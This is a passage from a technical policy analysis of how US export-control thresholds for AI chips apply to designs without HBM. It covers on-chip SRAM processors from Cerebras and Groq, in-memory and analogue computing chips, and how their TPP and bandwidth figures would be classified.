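|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop CPU | 8 | 4.0 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Desktop CPU | 16 | 5.0 | 5,120 | 10,240 |
| Server CPU | 64 | 2.9 | 11,878 | 23,757 |
| Gaming graphics chip | 80 | 2.5 | 12,800 | 25,600 |

The server CPU and the graphics chip would exceed a limit of 6,500 GB per second in either case, and the desktop CPU would exceed it with two reads per cycle. At 3 billion cycles per second, any CPU with at least 34 such cores would exceed the limit, as would any with at least 17 if each core made two reads per cycle. A control on that basis would cover a large part of the ordinary computer market.

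Dividing bandwidth by area, as BIS does for HBM, would not solve the problem. The server CPU has 1,500 square millimetres of logic, so its cache bandwidth density is about 7.9 GB per second per square millimetre. That is slightly higher than an HBM3 stack's density and almost four times the threshold in paragraph c.

Most of this bandwidth also does little to help run a large model. If the CPU has 256 MB of cache, it can hold less than 0.5% of a 70 GB model there. It has to read the rest from DRAM at about 610 GB per second, which limits it to about nine tokens per second for one user. Counting cache bandwidth would make the CPU look more than twice as capable as an H200.

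There is also no obvious way to decide which levels of memory to count. A byte may pass through three levels of cache and then a register, a tiny store inside the core, before it reaches the arithmetic units. An exporter who added up the bandwidth at every level would count that byte four times. Counting only the fastest level would measure register bandwidth, which mostly reflects the speed of the arithmetic, and TPP already covers that.

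Adding cache bandwidth to the January 2026 limits would leave ordinary CPUs mostly unaffected, because that policy applies only to chips that already need a licence, but it would disqualify the H200. The H200's DRAM delivers 4,800 GB per second, and its cache must be at least that fast to be useful, so the total would be at least 9,600 GB per second. BIS would have to either raise the limit, which would also allow chips with faster HBM to qualify, or set a separate limit for on-chip memory.

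### Narrower tests

BIS could restrict the test to chips designed or marketed for data centres, as it already does for slower processors. This would exclude the desktop CPU and the gaming chip, but the test would still cover the server CPU, for which the figure is most misleading.

A bandwidth test could also require a minimum TPP. A minimum of 1,600 would exempt many CPUs, but it would also exempt much of what the test is meant to catch, because chips below that minimum can be very good at decode. A chip just below 1,600 can perform about 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second. When serving one user, it performs two operations per weight, so it can use 100,000 GB per second of memory bandwidth, about 21 times what an H200 has.

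A test that combines bandwidth with capacity is more promising. It could ignore any level of on-chip memory that holds less than 100 megabytes in total, and control a chip if the remaining levels together deliver more than 20,000 GB per second. The server CPU's innermost caches would not count, because 64 caches of 64 kilobytes hold only about 4 megabytes. Its 256-megabyte shared cache would count, but shared caches are usually slower. If each core can read 32 bytes per cycle from it, the bandwidth is about 5,900 GB per second, well below the limit.

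The test would control a hypothetical AI chip of 800 square millimetres with 200 megabytes of SRAM that it can read at 50,000 GB per second. But its designer could divide it into four chips, each with 50 megabytes and 12,500 GB per second, and the test would control none of them. Storing a 70 GB model would then take 1,400 small chips instead of 350 large ones. The small chips would need more wiring and more packages, but a customer who is already connecting 350 chips might accept that.

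This is the problem that BIS avoided for HBM by dividing bandwidth by area, and the same method helps here once the small caches are out of the calculation:

| Chip | SRAM that counts (MB per mm²) | Bandwidth of that SRAM (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Server CPU, shared cache only | 0.17 | 4.0 |
| Hypothetical SRAM chip | 0.25 | 62.5 |
| One quarter of that chip | 0.25 | 62.5 |

Bandwidth clearly separates the AI chip from the CPU, while capacity alone barely does. A rule could control data-centre chips whose on-chip memory holds at least 0.1 megabytes per square millimetre and delivers at least 20 GB per second per square millimetre. Dividing the chip would not change either figure. A designer could lower both by adding unused silicon, but the AI chip would have to grow to more than three times its area to get below the bandwidth limit.

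Some other chips, such as network switches, could still exceed the limit. A switch stores data briefly before sending it on, so one that handles 50 trillion bits per second has to write 6,250 GB per second and read the same amount, for a total of 12,500 GB per second. On an 800-square-millimetre die, that comes to 15.6 GB per second per square millimetre, just below the limit, and a switch twice as fast would exceed it. BIS would need to exempt network equipment and raise the limit as ordinary chips improved.

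The government would also have to rely more on information from manufacturers. Few companies publish the bandwidth of each level of on-chip memory, and a factory cannot calculate it from a die's area. BIS could require applicants to report it, as it already does for interconnect bandwidth, but a company that believes its chip is uncontrolled has no reason to apply.

BIS could avoid defining memory by testing how fast a chip runs a standard model. The laboratories that check specifications under the January rule could measure tokens per second, wherever the chip stored its weights. But a chip with 200 MB of SRAM cannot run a 70 GB model alone, so the laboratory would have to test hundreds of chips together and divide the result among them. Speed also depends on software, which a customer could improve after delivery, so a chip that passed the test might be much faster a year later.

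Of these options, the density test on large on-chip memories seems the most practical. It would exclude nearly all CPUs, and companies could not avoid it by using smaller chips. It would still need a figure for how fast a processor reads its own memory, and that figure has a clear meaning only if the processor reads the memory before doing the arithmetic.

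## Chips that keep the model in on-chip SRAM

Cerebras and Groq, two companies founded in California in 2016, designed AI processors that use no HBM. They hold a model's weights in SRAM on the same silicon as the arithmetic units, and a large model is spread over as many chips as it needs. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a deal worth more than $20 billion to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras machines, according to the company's share prospectus (Cerebras, 2026). Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired most of its staff in December 2025, and now sells Groq's latest language processing unit (LPU) as the Groq 3.

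The table compares the current products with Nvidia's H200. Most of the figures come from the manufacturers. SemiAnalysis says only that the LPU's die is close to the largest size a factory can print, which is 858 square millimetres.

| | Cerebras WSE-3 | Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | Groq 3 LPU | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 44 GB SRAM | 44 GB SRAM | 0.5 GB SRAM | 141 GB HBM |
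| Bandwidth of that memory (GB/s) | 21,000,000 | 43,200,000 | 150,000 | 4,800 |
| Bandwidth to other chips (GB/s) | 150 | 300 | 2,500 | 900 |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 46,225 | 46,225 | Up to 858 | 814 |
| Manufacturer and process | TSMC, 5 nm | TSMC, 5 nm | Samsung, 4 nm | TSMC, 4 nm |

### Cerebras's wafer-sized processor

Chip factories usually print many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer and cut it into separate chips, but Cerebras keeps the wafer whole. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) describes a grid of 84 identical blocks, joined by wires that cross the strips where a factory would normally cut. Every wafer has some defects, so Cerebras prints 970,000 small cores, uses 900,000 of them and routes the wiring around the faulty ones. Each core has about 49 kilobytes of SRAM beside it.

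The earlier example model, with 70 billion one-byte weights and 80 layers, needs two wafers, with 40 layers on each. If each layer has its own region of a wafer, a token passes through the regions one at a time. One user therefore gets a fortieth of a wafer's bandwidth, or 525,000 GB per second, which limits that user to 7,500 tokens per second. The other regions can meanwhile work on other users' tokens.

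Arithmetic speed sets a tighter limit. Xie and colleagues estimate that a WSE-3 performs about 15,600 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which works out to about 390 trillion for one region. At 140 billion operations per token, one user could get at most about 2,800 tokens per second. Arithmetic is the bottleneck on this wafer, whereas decoding for one user on an H200 leaves the arithmetic units almost idle.

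The wafer's links to the outside are very slow for a chip of its size. This does little harm while the weights stay on the wafer, because only a layer's results cross between wafers. For a typical 70-billion-parameter model, those results are 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, and take a tenth of a microsecond to send at 150 GB per second. The link's own delay is longer, about five microseconds on the older system and two on the new one, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Loading 35 GB of weights through the same link would take almost a quarter of a second.

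Cerebras does use some off-chip memory. Each CS-3 system comes with a server that holds 6 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory for key-value caches. Moving a user's 1 GB cache onto the wafer takes about 7 milliseconds, which is too slow to do for every token but fast enough to resume an idle conversation.

### Groq's language processing unit

An LPU is a more conventional size, and Nvidia sells 256 of them in a rack called the LPX. StorageReview explains that the chip handles data in fixed rows of 320 elements and has separate kinds of unit for matrix multiplication, other arithmetic, memory and rearranging data.

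Groq's software works out in advance when each piece of data in an LPU will leave memory, cross a link and reach an arithmetic unit. This avoids the unpredictable delays that cache misses can cause in most processors, which decide what data to fetch next while running. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026), the schedule also covers the network, and each chip doubles as a router for its neighbours. Many chips can therefore work like one large processor, without circuits to manage queues between them.

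Each LPU holds half a gigabyte, so the 70 GB model needs 140 of them. If the chips read their shares of the weights one after another, a single user could get at most about 2,100 tokens per second. If four chips share each step and read at the same time, the limit rises to about 8,600, but they have to combine their results. The rack's advertised total of 40 million GB per second is available to one user only if all 256 chips read at once.

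Nvidia designed the LPX to work beside racks of its Rubin GPUs, which have HBM. The GPUs process the prompt and can also compute attention, the part of each layer that reads the key-value cache, while the LPUs multiply by the weights. The system divides users into small groups so that the GPUs can work on one group while the LPUs work on another. In another arrangement, one rack drafts several tokens ahead for the other to check, and the two exchange only the drafts. A customer who follows Nvidia's design therefore needs less HBM for a given speed, but still needs some.

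The LPX rack also contains 12 TB of DDR5, about 47 GB for each LPU, according to the technical summary *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*. This memory is far too slow to supply weights for every token.

### How many chips a model needs

The next table works out the number of processors needed for the weights alone. Each has to hold its share in SRAM.

| Model | Weights (GB) | WSE-3 wafers | Groq 3 LPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
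| 70 billion parameters, 4-bit | 35 | 1 | 70 |
| 70 billion parameters, 8-bit | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| 70 billion parameters, 16-bit | 140 | 4 | 280 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 670 | 16 | 1,340 |

The key-value caches need memory in addition to the model. Two wafers have 18 GB left after storing the 8-bit model, enough for 18 users at 1 GB each, and a full LPX rack has 58 GB left, enough for 58. The single chip with 144 GB of HBM in the earlier example had room for 74. Moving idle caches to DDR5 or running attention on GPUs eases the shortage, but each active user's cache still has to be in fast memory somewhere.

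Two WSE-3 wafers contain 92,450 square millimetres of advanced logic silicon, about 114 times as much as the H200's processor die. Each wafer stores just under 1 megabyte per square millimetre, while an HBM3 stack, with its 12 layers of DRAM, stores about 234 megabytes in the same area.

Xie and colleagues estimate that TSMC charges about $20,000 for the wafer, or roughly $450 per gigabyte of SRAM. The figure is half that if the memory is assigned only the cost of the area it occupies. A dealer reported a price of $4,000 for smuggled HBM3E in China, which is about $111 per gigabyte for a 36 GB stack. Even black-market HBM is cheaper per gigabyte than SRAM. The wafer is also a small part of the system's cost. A CS-3 needs its own cooling and a power supply that can deliver 25 kilowatts to a single piece of silicon, and Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a rack, including its memory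 server, cost $450,000.

Some customers pay this because they value speed highly. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 it advertised as 2.5 times as fast, and Xie and colleagues report that this mode accounted for 80 percent of their firm's AI spending in April 2026.

### Why SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking

For decades, each new manufacturing process fit much more SRAM into the same area, but that has largely ended. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell measured 0.027 square micrometres in its 7 nanometre process and 0.021 in both its 5 nanometre process and the main version of its 3 nanometre process. The 2 nanometre process improved SRAM density by only about a tenth.

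Part of the reason is that the six transistors in a cell have to be carefully balanced. The cell must keep its bit when the chip reads it but change when the chip writes to it, and these needs conflict. Smaller transistors vary more from one to the next, which upsets the balance. An LPU has 4 billion cells, so even a very low failure rate matters.

In the processes from 16 to 3 nanometres, current flows through thin vertical fins in each transistor. Designers could also shrink logic by using fewer fins per transistor, but the densest SRAM cells already had only one. Finer wires are a further problem for SRAM because their higher resistance slows the signals that select and read a cell.

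Cerebras's WSE-2, made in a 7 nanometre process, had 40 GB of SRAM, according to Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*. The 5 nanometre WSE-3 has the same area and over 50 percent more transistors, but only 10 percent more SRAM.

At 0.021 square micrometres each, the WSE-3's memory cells would cover about 7,400 square millimetres. That is about a third of the area that Xie and colleagues say is devoted to SRAM, which is half the wafer, or about 23,000 square millimetres. Much of the rest probably goes to the circuits that let hundreds of thousands of small memories work at once. A designer could pack the memory more tightly by using fewer, larger blocks, but would lose bandwidth.

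Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on top of the wafer in its CS-6 system and use some of the space now taken by SRAM for more arithmetic circuits, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The company has given few details, but the plan suggests that it does not expect SRAM alone to keep up with the growth of models.

### Measured speeds

The best independent result comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services. In August 2026 it measured 3,400 tokens per second on an LPX system running Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, with 100,000 tokens of context. An H200's memory would limit it to about 155 tokens per second on this model, assuming one-byte weights and one token per pass.

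Nvidia advertised the result as four times as fast as the nearest competitor, which ServeTheHome thinks was a Cerebras CS-3. That would put the CS-3 at about 850 tokens per second. But StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that Nvidia's system was private and not yet released, while its competitors were running live public services. A system reserved for a test has an advantage over one serving customers, so the fourfold lead may not last.

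Cerebras claims that its newer CS-4, which has three WSE-3 Turbo wafers, generates more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user on GPT-OSS-120B, according to StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*. OpenAI runs a mode called Ultrafast on Cerebras hardware, and The Next Web reports that this mode makes GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 14 times as fast.

All these gains are much smaller than the difference in bandwidth. An LPX rack has more than 8,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H200, but its measured speed was about 22 times the H200's theoretical limit. If BIS ever limits SRAM bandwidth, it should not expect the figure to predict speed as DRAM bandwidth roughly does.

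Serving each user faster also reduces total output. Nvidia's charts, as described by ServeTheHome, show that adding LPUs can make a GPU system up to five times as productive at the highest speeds per user, but GPUs alone produce more tokens for the same power when users can wait.

### Classification under entry 3A090

Paragraph c does not apply to any of these products. None contains HBM, and their SRAM is part of the processor. The DDR5 in the servers has a bandwidth density far below the threshold.

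Paragraphs a and b do apply, because the chips are fast at arithmetic. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the WSE-3, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. BIS counts only the speed on dense matrices, which is about 15,600 trillion. The Turbo runs twice as fast. The LPU's figure is the rack's 315,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second divided by 256.

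| Processor | Dense operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-2 | 7,500 | 16 | 120,000 | 2.6 | a.1 |
| WSE-3 | 15,625 | 16 | 250,000 | 5.4 | a.1 |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 31,250 | 16 | 500,000 | 10.8 | a.1 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 1,230 | 8 | 9,844 | At least 11.5 | a.1 |

All four chips have a TPP above 4,800, so exporting them to China requires a licence regardless of their performance density. Entry 4A090 covers the systems built around them.

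The wafers score so highly partly because each one counts as a single chip. If Cerebras cut a WSE-3 into its 84 blocks, each block would have a TPP of 2,976, a density of 5.4 and about as much SRAM as an LPU. That would put it in paragraph b, where License Exception NAC is available. Half a block would have 262 megabytes of SRAM, 26 times the memory bandwidth of an H200 and a TPP of 1,488, which would put it outside both paragraphs. A customer would need 268 of these half-blocks to hold the 70 GB model, plus a network to connect them, and Cerebras built the wafer to avoid having to connect many separate chips.

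### A slower LPU could avoid the control

Nvidia could bring the LPU below the thresholds more easily, by disabling arithmetic units as it did for the H20. The LPU's die is probably large enough that cutting its TPP to just under 2,400, about a quarter of its present score, would take the chip outside both paragraphs.

Such a chip would still be almost as fast for a single user. The LPU reads 150,000 GB of weights per second, so 300 trillion operations per second are enough to keep up with the memory. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of 2,400. In the time it takes to read a weight, the full LPU can apply it to about four users' tokens. The slower version could apply it to only one, so it would produce fewer tokens in total.

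There is no sign that Nvidia plans such a chip. The published thresholds would not stop it, but BIS could do so with a direct notice, as it did with the H20.

### The January 2026 test

The WSE-3 cannot qualify for case-by-case review, because its TPP is about 12 times the limit of 21,000.

The LPU falls well within both limits, because its TPP is less than half the maximum and its SRAM counts as zero toward the memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB per second. Even if BIS counted all the DDR5 in the rack, an LPU would need more than 120 standard modules to itself to reach the bandwidth limit. If SRAM counted as DRAM does, the LPU's bandwidth would be 23 times the limit.

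A chip's release date may still make it ineligible. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that eligible chips must have been commercially available in the United States when it published the rule on 15 January 2026. That requirement would exclude the Groq 3, which Nvidia announced in March, along with the WSE-3 Turbo and any other later product.

However, the regulation itself contains no such condition. Under its volume condition, a new chip's allowance starts at zero and rises as American sales grow. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its summary, so the LPU can probably qualify. But a case-by-case policy does not guarantee approval, and a reviewer who wanted to refuse a newer chip could cite the summary as evidence of BIS's intent.

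### The report of LPUs for China

In August 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia would ship small batches of LPUs to China by the end of the year and already had several orders. The story, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, relied on two Nvidia employees. They said the silicon was the same as in the standard Groq 3 because it already complied with US rules. Nvidia had supposedly changed only the software that divides work between GPU and LPU, so that the LPU could run beside processors available in China instead of Rubin GPUs, which are not available there.

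Nvidia called the report incorrect. A spokesperson said the company had no LPU sales in China and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap". Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026) notes that Reuters had also reported in March that Nvidia was preparing chips for China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the story about LPUs "totally false". Tom's Hardware observes that the August denial is narrower, since it does not rule out selling the standard chip in China later.

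The specifications make the employees' account legally plausible, but that doesn't show that Nvidia had such a plan. Nvidia would still need a licence for an unmodified LPU, though BIS might review the application case by case. Leaving the chip unchanged would also help Nvidia meet the volume condition, because American sales of the same product would count towards the allowance.

US permission might not be enough for sales to China. Chinese officials blocked purchases of the H20 in 2025 and were slow to allow imports of the H200. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia said in November 2026 that it was no longer shipping Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. The halt would also make it harder to use LPUs in China as Nvidia intends, because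 buyers would have to pair them with GPUs they already owned or with Chinese processors.

### Cerebras's export licences

*Risk Factors*, in Cerebras's 2026 share-offering filing, states that the company has licences to export its CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 systems to two customers in the United Arab Emirates, the technology group G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The licences require Cerebras and its customers to take strict security measures against diversion, and the US government can revoke them if either side fails to comply.

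The two customers provided 86 percent of Cerebras's $510 million revenue in 2025, so the company had a strong commercial reason to accept these conditions. The licences confirm that an AI system without HBM is still subject to export controls. They are weak evidence of how BIS would treat an application for China, where a wafer would face a presumption of denial.

Cerebras also rents out computing power through its own cloud service, which makes the November 2026 rule on remote access more relevant to it. The rule's threshold for services to Chinese companies is 12 million TPP, equivalent to 48 WSE-3 wafers or 24 of the Turbo version.

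## Chips that compute inside the memory array

In the Cerebras and Groq chips, an arithmetic unit still has to read each weight from nearby SRAM before using it. In-memory computing avoids most of that reading because the array that holds the weights also multiplies them by the inputs, and only the results leave the array. HBM with built-in arithmetic works partly this way, but it serves mainly as memory for another processor.

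Analogue in-memory chips use the electrical properties of the memory cells to do the arithmetic, while digital ones place small logic circuits among SRAM cells. The difference matters legally because paragraphs a and b of entry 3A090 apply to chips with "digital processing units".

### Multiplying with voltages and currents

An analogue array stores each weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a memory cell. In phase-change memory, the material in a cell can be crystalline, glassy or somewhere in between, so the cell can hold a continuous range of values instead of only 0 and 1, according to IBM Research. Flash memory gets a similar range by varying the charge trapped in each cell. Resistive memory uses materials whose resistance changes after a voltage pulse. All three keep their weights when the power is off.

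The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows of the array. The current through each cell equals its conductance times the voltage, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire:

I = Σ (G × V)

Suppose a column has three cells with conductances of 10, 20 and 5 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 volts. The cells produce currents of 2, 2 and 1.5 microamps, so the column's wire carries 5.5 microamps, which is the sum of the three products of conductance and voltage. The weights stay in the cells throughout. An array with 256 rows and 256 columns performs 65,536 of these multiplications at the same time.

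A conductance cannot be negative, so designers use extra cells for each weight and subtract one column's current from another's.

### Converters, noise and drift

The rest of the system is digital, so each column needs an analogue-to-digital converter to turn its current into a number. The converters take up much of the chip and limit its precision. An exact sum of 512 products, each of an 8-bit input and a 4-bit weight, needs about 21 bits. A converter that precise would be far too large and slow to put on every column, so designers accept some rounding.

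*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes one such converter. The chip, from IBM and the memory maker Micron, joins a flash memory die to a 14 nanometre logic die by hybrid bonding. The converter counts how many times a column's current fills a small capacitor. The chip feeds in each 8-bit input in slices, and any charge left in the capacitor at the end of a slice is normally lost. Carrying that charge over to the next slice reduced the error markedly, while rounding up made almost no difference.

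The memory cells add errors of their own. The chip cannot set a conductance exactly, the wires have some resistance, and every reading contains noise. *Phase change memory-based hardware accelerators for deep neural networks* also lists drift, a gradual change in conductance after programming, which makes the stored weights less accurate.

The flash chip can set each cell to one of 16 levels, or 4 bits, but its results are only about as precise as those of a digital chip with 3- to 4-bit weights. The team tested it on two sets of small images with a network of 11 million weights. With ten categories of image, accuracy fell from 96.39 percent in software to 95.96 percent on the chip, and with 100 categories it fell from 79.8 to 76.57 percent. Most neural networks tolerate weights of about 4 bits, but the larger drop with 100 categories suggests that the errors matter more when the task is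 harder.

### Digital arithmetic in SRAM

Digital in-memory chips avoid these errors because they work with ordinary bits. GSI Technology's *Matrix Multiplication and Efficiency of Multimodal LLM with Gemini-II* explains that a chip can build any multiplication from simple steps. To multiply 5 by 3, which are 101 and 11 in binary, it multiplies 101 by each bit of 11, shifts the second result one place left, and adds 101 to 1010 to get 1111, or 15. SRAM arrays can do many of these one-bit multiplications at once, and adders in or beside the array do the rest.

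The main drawback is low capacity. A digital chip from 2026 in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison holds about 137,000 weights per square millimetre, while their own flash chip holds 4.8 million. The digital chip also shares its arithmetic circuits to save space. It stores about 131,000 weights, but its speed works out to 1,024 multiplications per step.

The digital chip performs about 63 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with about 4 to 21 trillion for the analogue chips, even though supporters of analogue computing usually emphasise energy. The digital figure excludes the energy needed to reload weights, and a chip with so little memory would have to reload them constantly to run a large model.

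### IBM's NorthPole

NorthPole, an AI chip from IBM, is better described as "near-memory" than in-memory. Each of its 256 cores multiplies in ordinary digital arithmetic units next to its own block of SRAM, rather than inside the memory array. In this respect it resembles Cerebras's wafer more than IBM's analogue chips. NorthPole is still often grouped with in-memory chips, and it fits the broad definition in *A Modern Primer on Processing-In-Memory* (2020), which includes computing near where data is stored.

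*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that runs language models without reading any weights from outside the chips. Each chip measures 800 square millimetres, is made on a 12 nanometre process and has 224 megabytes of memory. It reads that memory at about 13,000 GB per second, 2.7 times the memory bandwidth of an H200.

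IBM's Granite model with 8 billion parameters needs 84 cards. With 28 users, each gets a token every 2.8 milliseconds, about 357 per second. The weights are 4 bits each and the other values 8 bits. After two weeks of further training to adapt the model to these formats, it averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original 16-bit model.

The speed is respectable but not exceptional. Reading 4 GB of weights at 13,000 GB per second takes about 0.3 milliseconds, so most of the 2.8 milliseconds is spent on other work, such as passing results through a long chain of cards. An H200's bandwidth could in theory support up to 1,200 tokens per second for a single user of the same model. NorthPole is also short of memory. Doubling the context from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 halves the number of users it can serve, because the key-value caches must also fit on the chips.

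### Language models on analogue chips

Analogue chips have run much smaller language models. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (2025) reports a test with ALBERT, a model that reuses the same weights in all 12 of its layers. The team stored the model's 7.1 million distinct weights in 28.3 million phase-change cells on one chip. Average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8 percent below the software version's.

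The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples is almost 10,000 times as large as ALBERT. Storing its weights at the density of an IBM phase-change chip from 2023 would take just over a million square millimetres of silicon, or about 1,300 dies of 800 square millimetres. The weights would fit on 18 such dies at the density of the new flash chip.

In theory, those 18 dies could generate about 720 tokens per second for one user, roughly ten times the H200's limit. The flash cells lie in 48 tiers, and only one tier of each array computes at a time, so using every weight in an array once takes 48 steps of 360 nanoseconds, or about 17 microseconds. If each of the model's 80 layers has its own arrays and keeps them all busy, a token takes 80 times as long, or about 1.4 milliseconds.

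This estimate leaves out attention and communication between the dies, and it assumes that a large model would still work well with such imprecise weights. Nobody has shown that for this chip, whose largest test used 11 million weights. Narayanan and colleagues expect DRAM to hold the key-value cache, so their approach, if it succeeds, will reduce the need for fast DRAM but not eliminate it.

### How the chips score

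The table gives the TPP of seven chips, using the 8-bit length of the inputs for the analogue chips. The speeds come from Narayanan and colleagues' comparison, except those of NorthPole and Mythic's M1076. Vision Systems Design's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2022) gives Mythic's advertised speed of 25 trillion operations per second.

| Chip | Memory | Process (nm) | Area (mm²) | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP | TPP per mm² |
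|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Micron, 2026 | 3D flash, analogue | 14 | 5 | 2.92 | 23 | 4.7 |
| IBM speech chip, 2023 | Phase-change, analogue | 14 | 132.5 | 69.6 | 557 | 4.2 |
| IBM 64-core chip, 2023 | Phase-change, analogue | 14 | 40.7 | 63.1 | 505 | 12.4 |
| Resistive chip, 2025 | Resistive, analogue | 65 | 16.5 | 0.228 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Mythic M1076 | Flash, analogue | 40 | 190 | 25 | 200 | 1.1 |
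| Digital chip, 2026 | SRAM, digital | 16 | 0.93 | 1.58 | 13 | 13.6 |
| IBM NorthPole | SRAM, near-memory | 12 | 800 | 208 | 1,667 | 2.1 |

For some of the smaller chips, the area includes only the computing circuits. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio et al., 2023) describes the speech chip, which has 35 million phase-change cells in 34 arrays.

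Six of the seven chips have a TPP below 1,600, the lowest threshold in paragraphs a and b. NorthPole's is slightly above it, but its performance density of 2.1 is below the 3.2 that paragraph b requires at that TPP. Paragraph b would apply if NorthPole's speed rose by 44 percent, to a TPP of 2,400. DeBole and colleagues mention that users can trade power for speed, so a faster setting could bring the chip under paragraph b.

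NorthPole would also pass the transistor test for packaging companies, because its 22 billion transistors are below the limit of 30 billion.

The other chips score low mainly because they are small. An 800-square-millimetre chip filled with the circuits from IBM and Micron's flash chip would have a TPP of about 3,700 and a performance density of 4.7, which would put it in paragraph b. The digital chip's circuits would give a TPP of almost 11,000 on the same area and fall under paragraph a. A real chip of that size would score somewhat lower, because it would need space for communication and other functions. Mythic's design would still have a TPP below 1,600 at that size, but it uses a much older 40-nanometre process.

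### Is an analogue array a "digital processing unit"?

The original entry of October 2022 covered analogue chips explicitly. BIS wrote one paragraph for digital processors, a second for other digital computing units, a third for "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units and a fourth for adding up the results. The entry's examples included units that use memristors, a kind of resistive memory, and units that store analogue weights in memory that keeps its contents without power.

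A year later BIS replaced the four paragraphs with the current ones, which refer only to chips "having one or more digital processing units". BIS said the change simplified the text and widened the control, but the new text no longer mentions analogue units.

An analogue array by itself is probably not a digital processing unit, because its inputs are voltages, its weights are conductances and its results are currents. BIS put digital and analogue units in separate paragraphs in 2022, so it evidently saw them as different, and it kept only the word "digital".

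An exporter who argued the opposite could point to the note that lists "in-memory processors" among the chips the entry covers. BIS was trying to widen the control, so it seems unlikely that it meant to release a whole class of chips. But the same list already accompanied the 2022 paragraphs, when analogue units had their own paragraph, and the term would still cover digital in-memory chips today if analogue ones were excluded.

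The array usually shares the chip with other circuits. *Deep neural network inference with a 64-core in-memory compute chip* explains that analogue arrays must work with digital circuits on the same chip to speed up a complete model. The Diana chip (IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine, 2022) pairs a large analogue array with a smaller, more precise digital one. Such chips clearly have a digital processing unit, so the remaining dispute is whether the analogue part counts towards their TPP.

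A single digital processing unit probably brings a chip within the control paragraphs and requires the exporter to count everything on the chip that multiplies. Under the technical note that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in 2025, the exporter adds up TPP over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", a phrase that doesn't include the word "digital".

The rival view is that the note only explains how to measure the units named in the paragraph, which are digital. The formula also gives this view some support, because it depends on bit length, a property of digital numbers.

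Counting the analogue operations can change the result. Suppose a 14 nanometre chip of 800 square millimetres performs 400 trillion analogue operations per second on 8-bit inputs, and its digital units perform another 20 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The digital units alone have a TPP of 320. With the analogue operations included, the TPP is 3,520 and the performance density is 4.4, so the chip falls under paragraph b.

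A company could try to avoid the question by moving the digital units to a separate chip. The IBM and Micron prototype already comes close to this, since it does the multiplications while outside software does the rest of the network's calculations. BIS could argue that the controller and digital counters still on the prototype's logic die process data, but a controller that only sets the timing of an array is a weak example of a processing unit.

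BIS could close the gap by deleting the word "digital" from the two paragraphs, or by restoring the mention of analogue units.

### The bit length of an analogue multiplication

Even if analogue operations count, TPP also depends on the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. On IBM's phase-change and flash chips, the digital input has 8 bits before the chip turns it into a voltage or a series of pulses, and the weight has about 4, so the best value for the bit length is 8.

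An exporter might prefer to calculate TPP from the precision that the chip actually achieves. *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age* puts this at 3 to 4 bits for the 64-core chip. Using 4 bits would halve its TPP, from 505 to 252. An exporter could also argue for 4 bits on the flash chip, because it applies each input in slices. If a one-bit slice counts as the input, the 4-bit weight is the longer number.

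These arguments do not fit the definition well, because it refers to the length of the inputs, not the accuracy of the result. Effective precision also varies with the data and the age of the cells, so two laboratories could reach different figures for the same chip. A user of the flash chip supplies 8-bit numbers, however the chip handles them internally. Treating one slice as the input would mean counting every slice as a separate operation, so the TPP would not necessarily fall.

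In the 2022 text, BIS avoided this problem by multiplying an analogue unit's speed by 8, whatever its precision. That text is no longer in force, but it suggests that BIS would consider 8 reasonable. The 2022 method also counted more operations, giving 1,023 for a column with 256 inputs and 256 weights, while the present method gives 512. The 64-core chip would have scored about 1,010 under the old method, still far below the 2022 threshold of 4,800.

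### Peak speed and the converters

The cells in an analogue array can respond faster than the converters can measure them. TPP uses the highest theoretical speed, so it might seem that an exporter should ignore the converters when calculating it.

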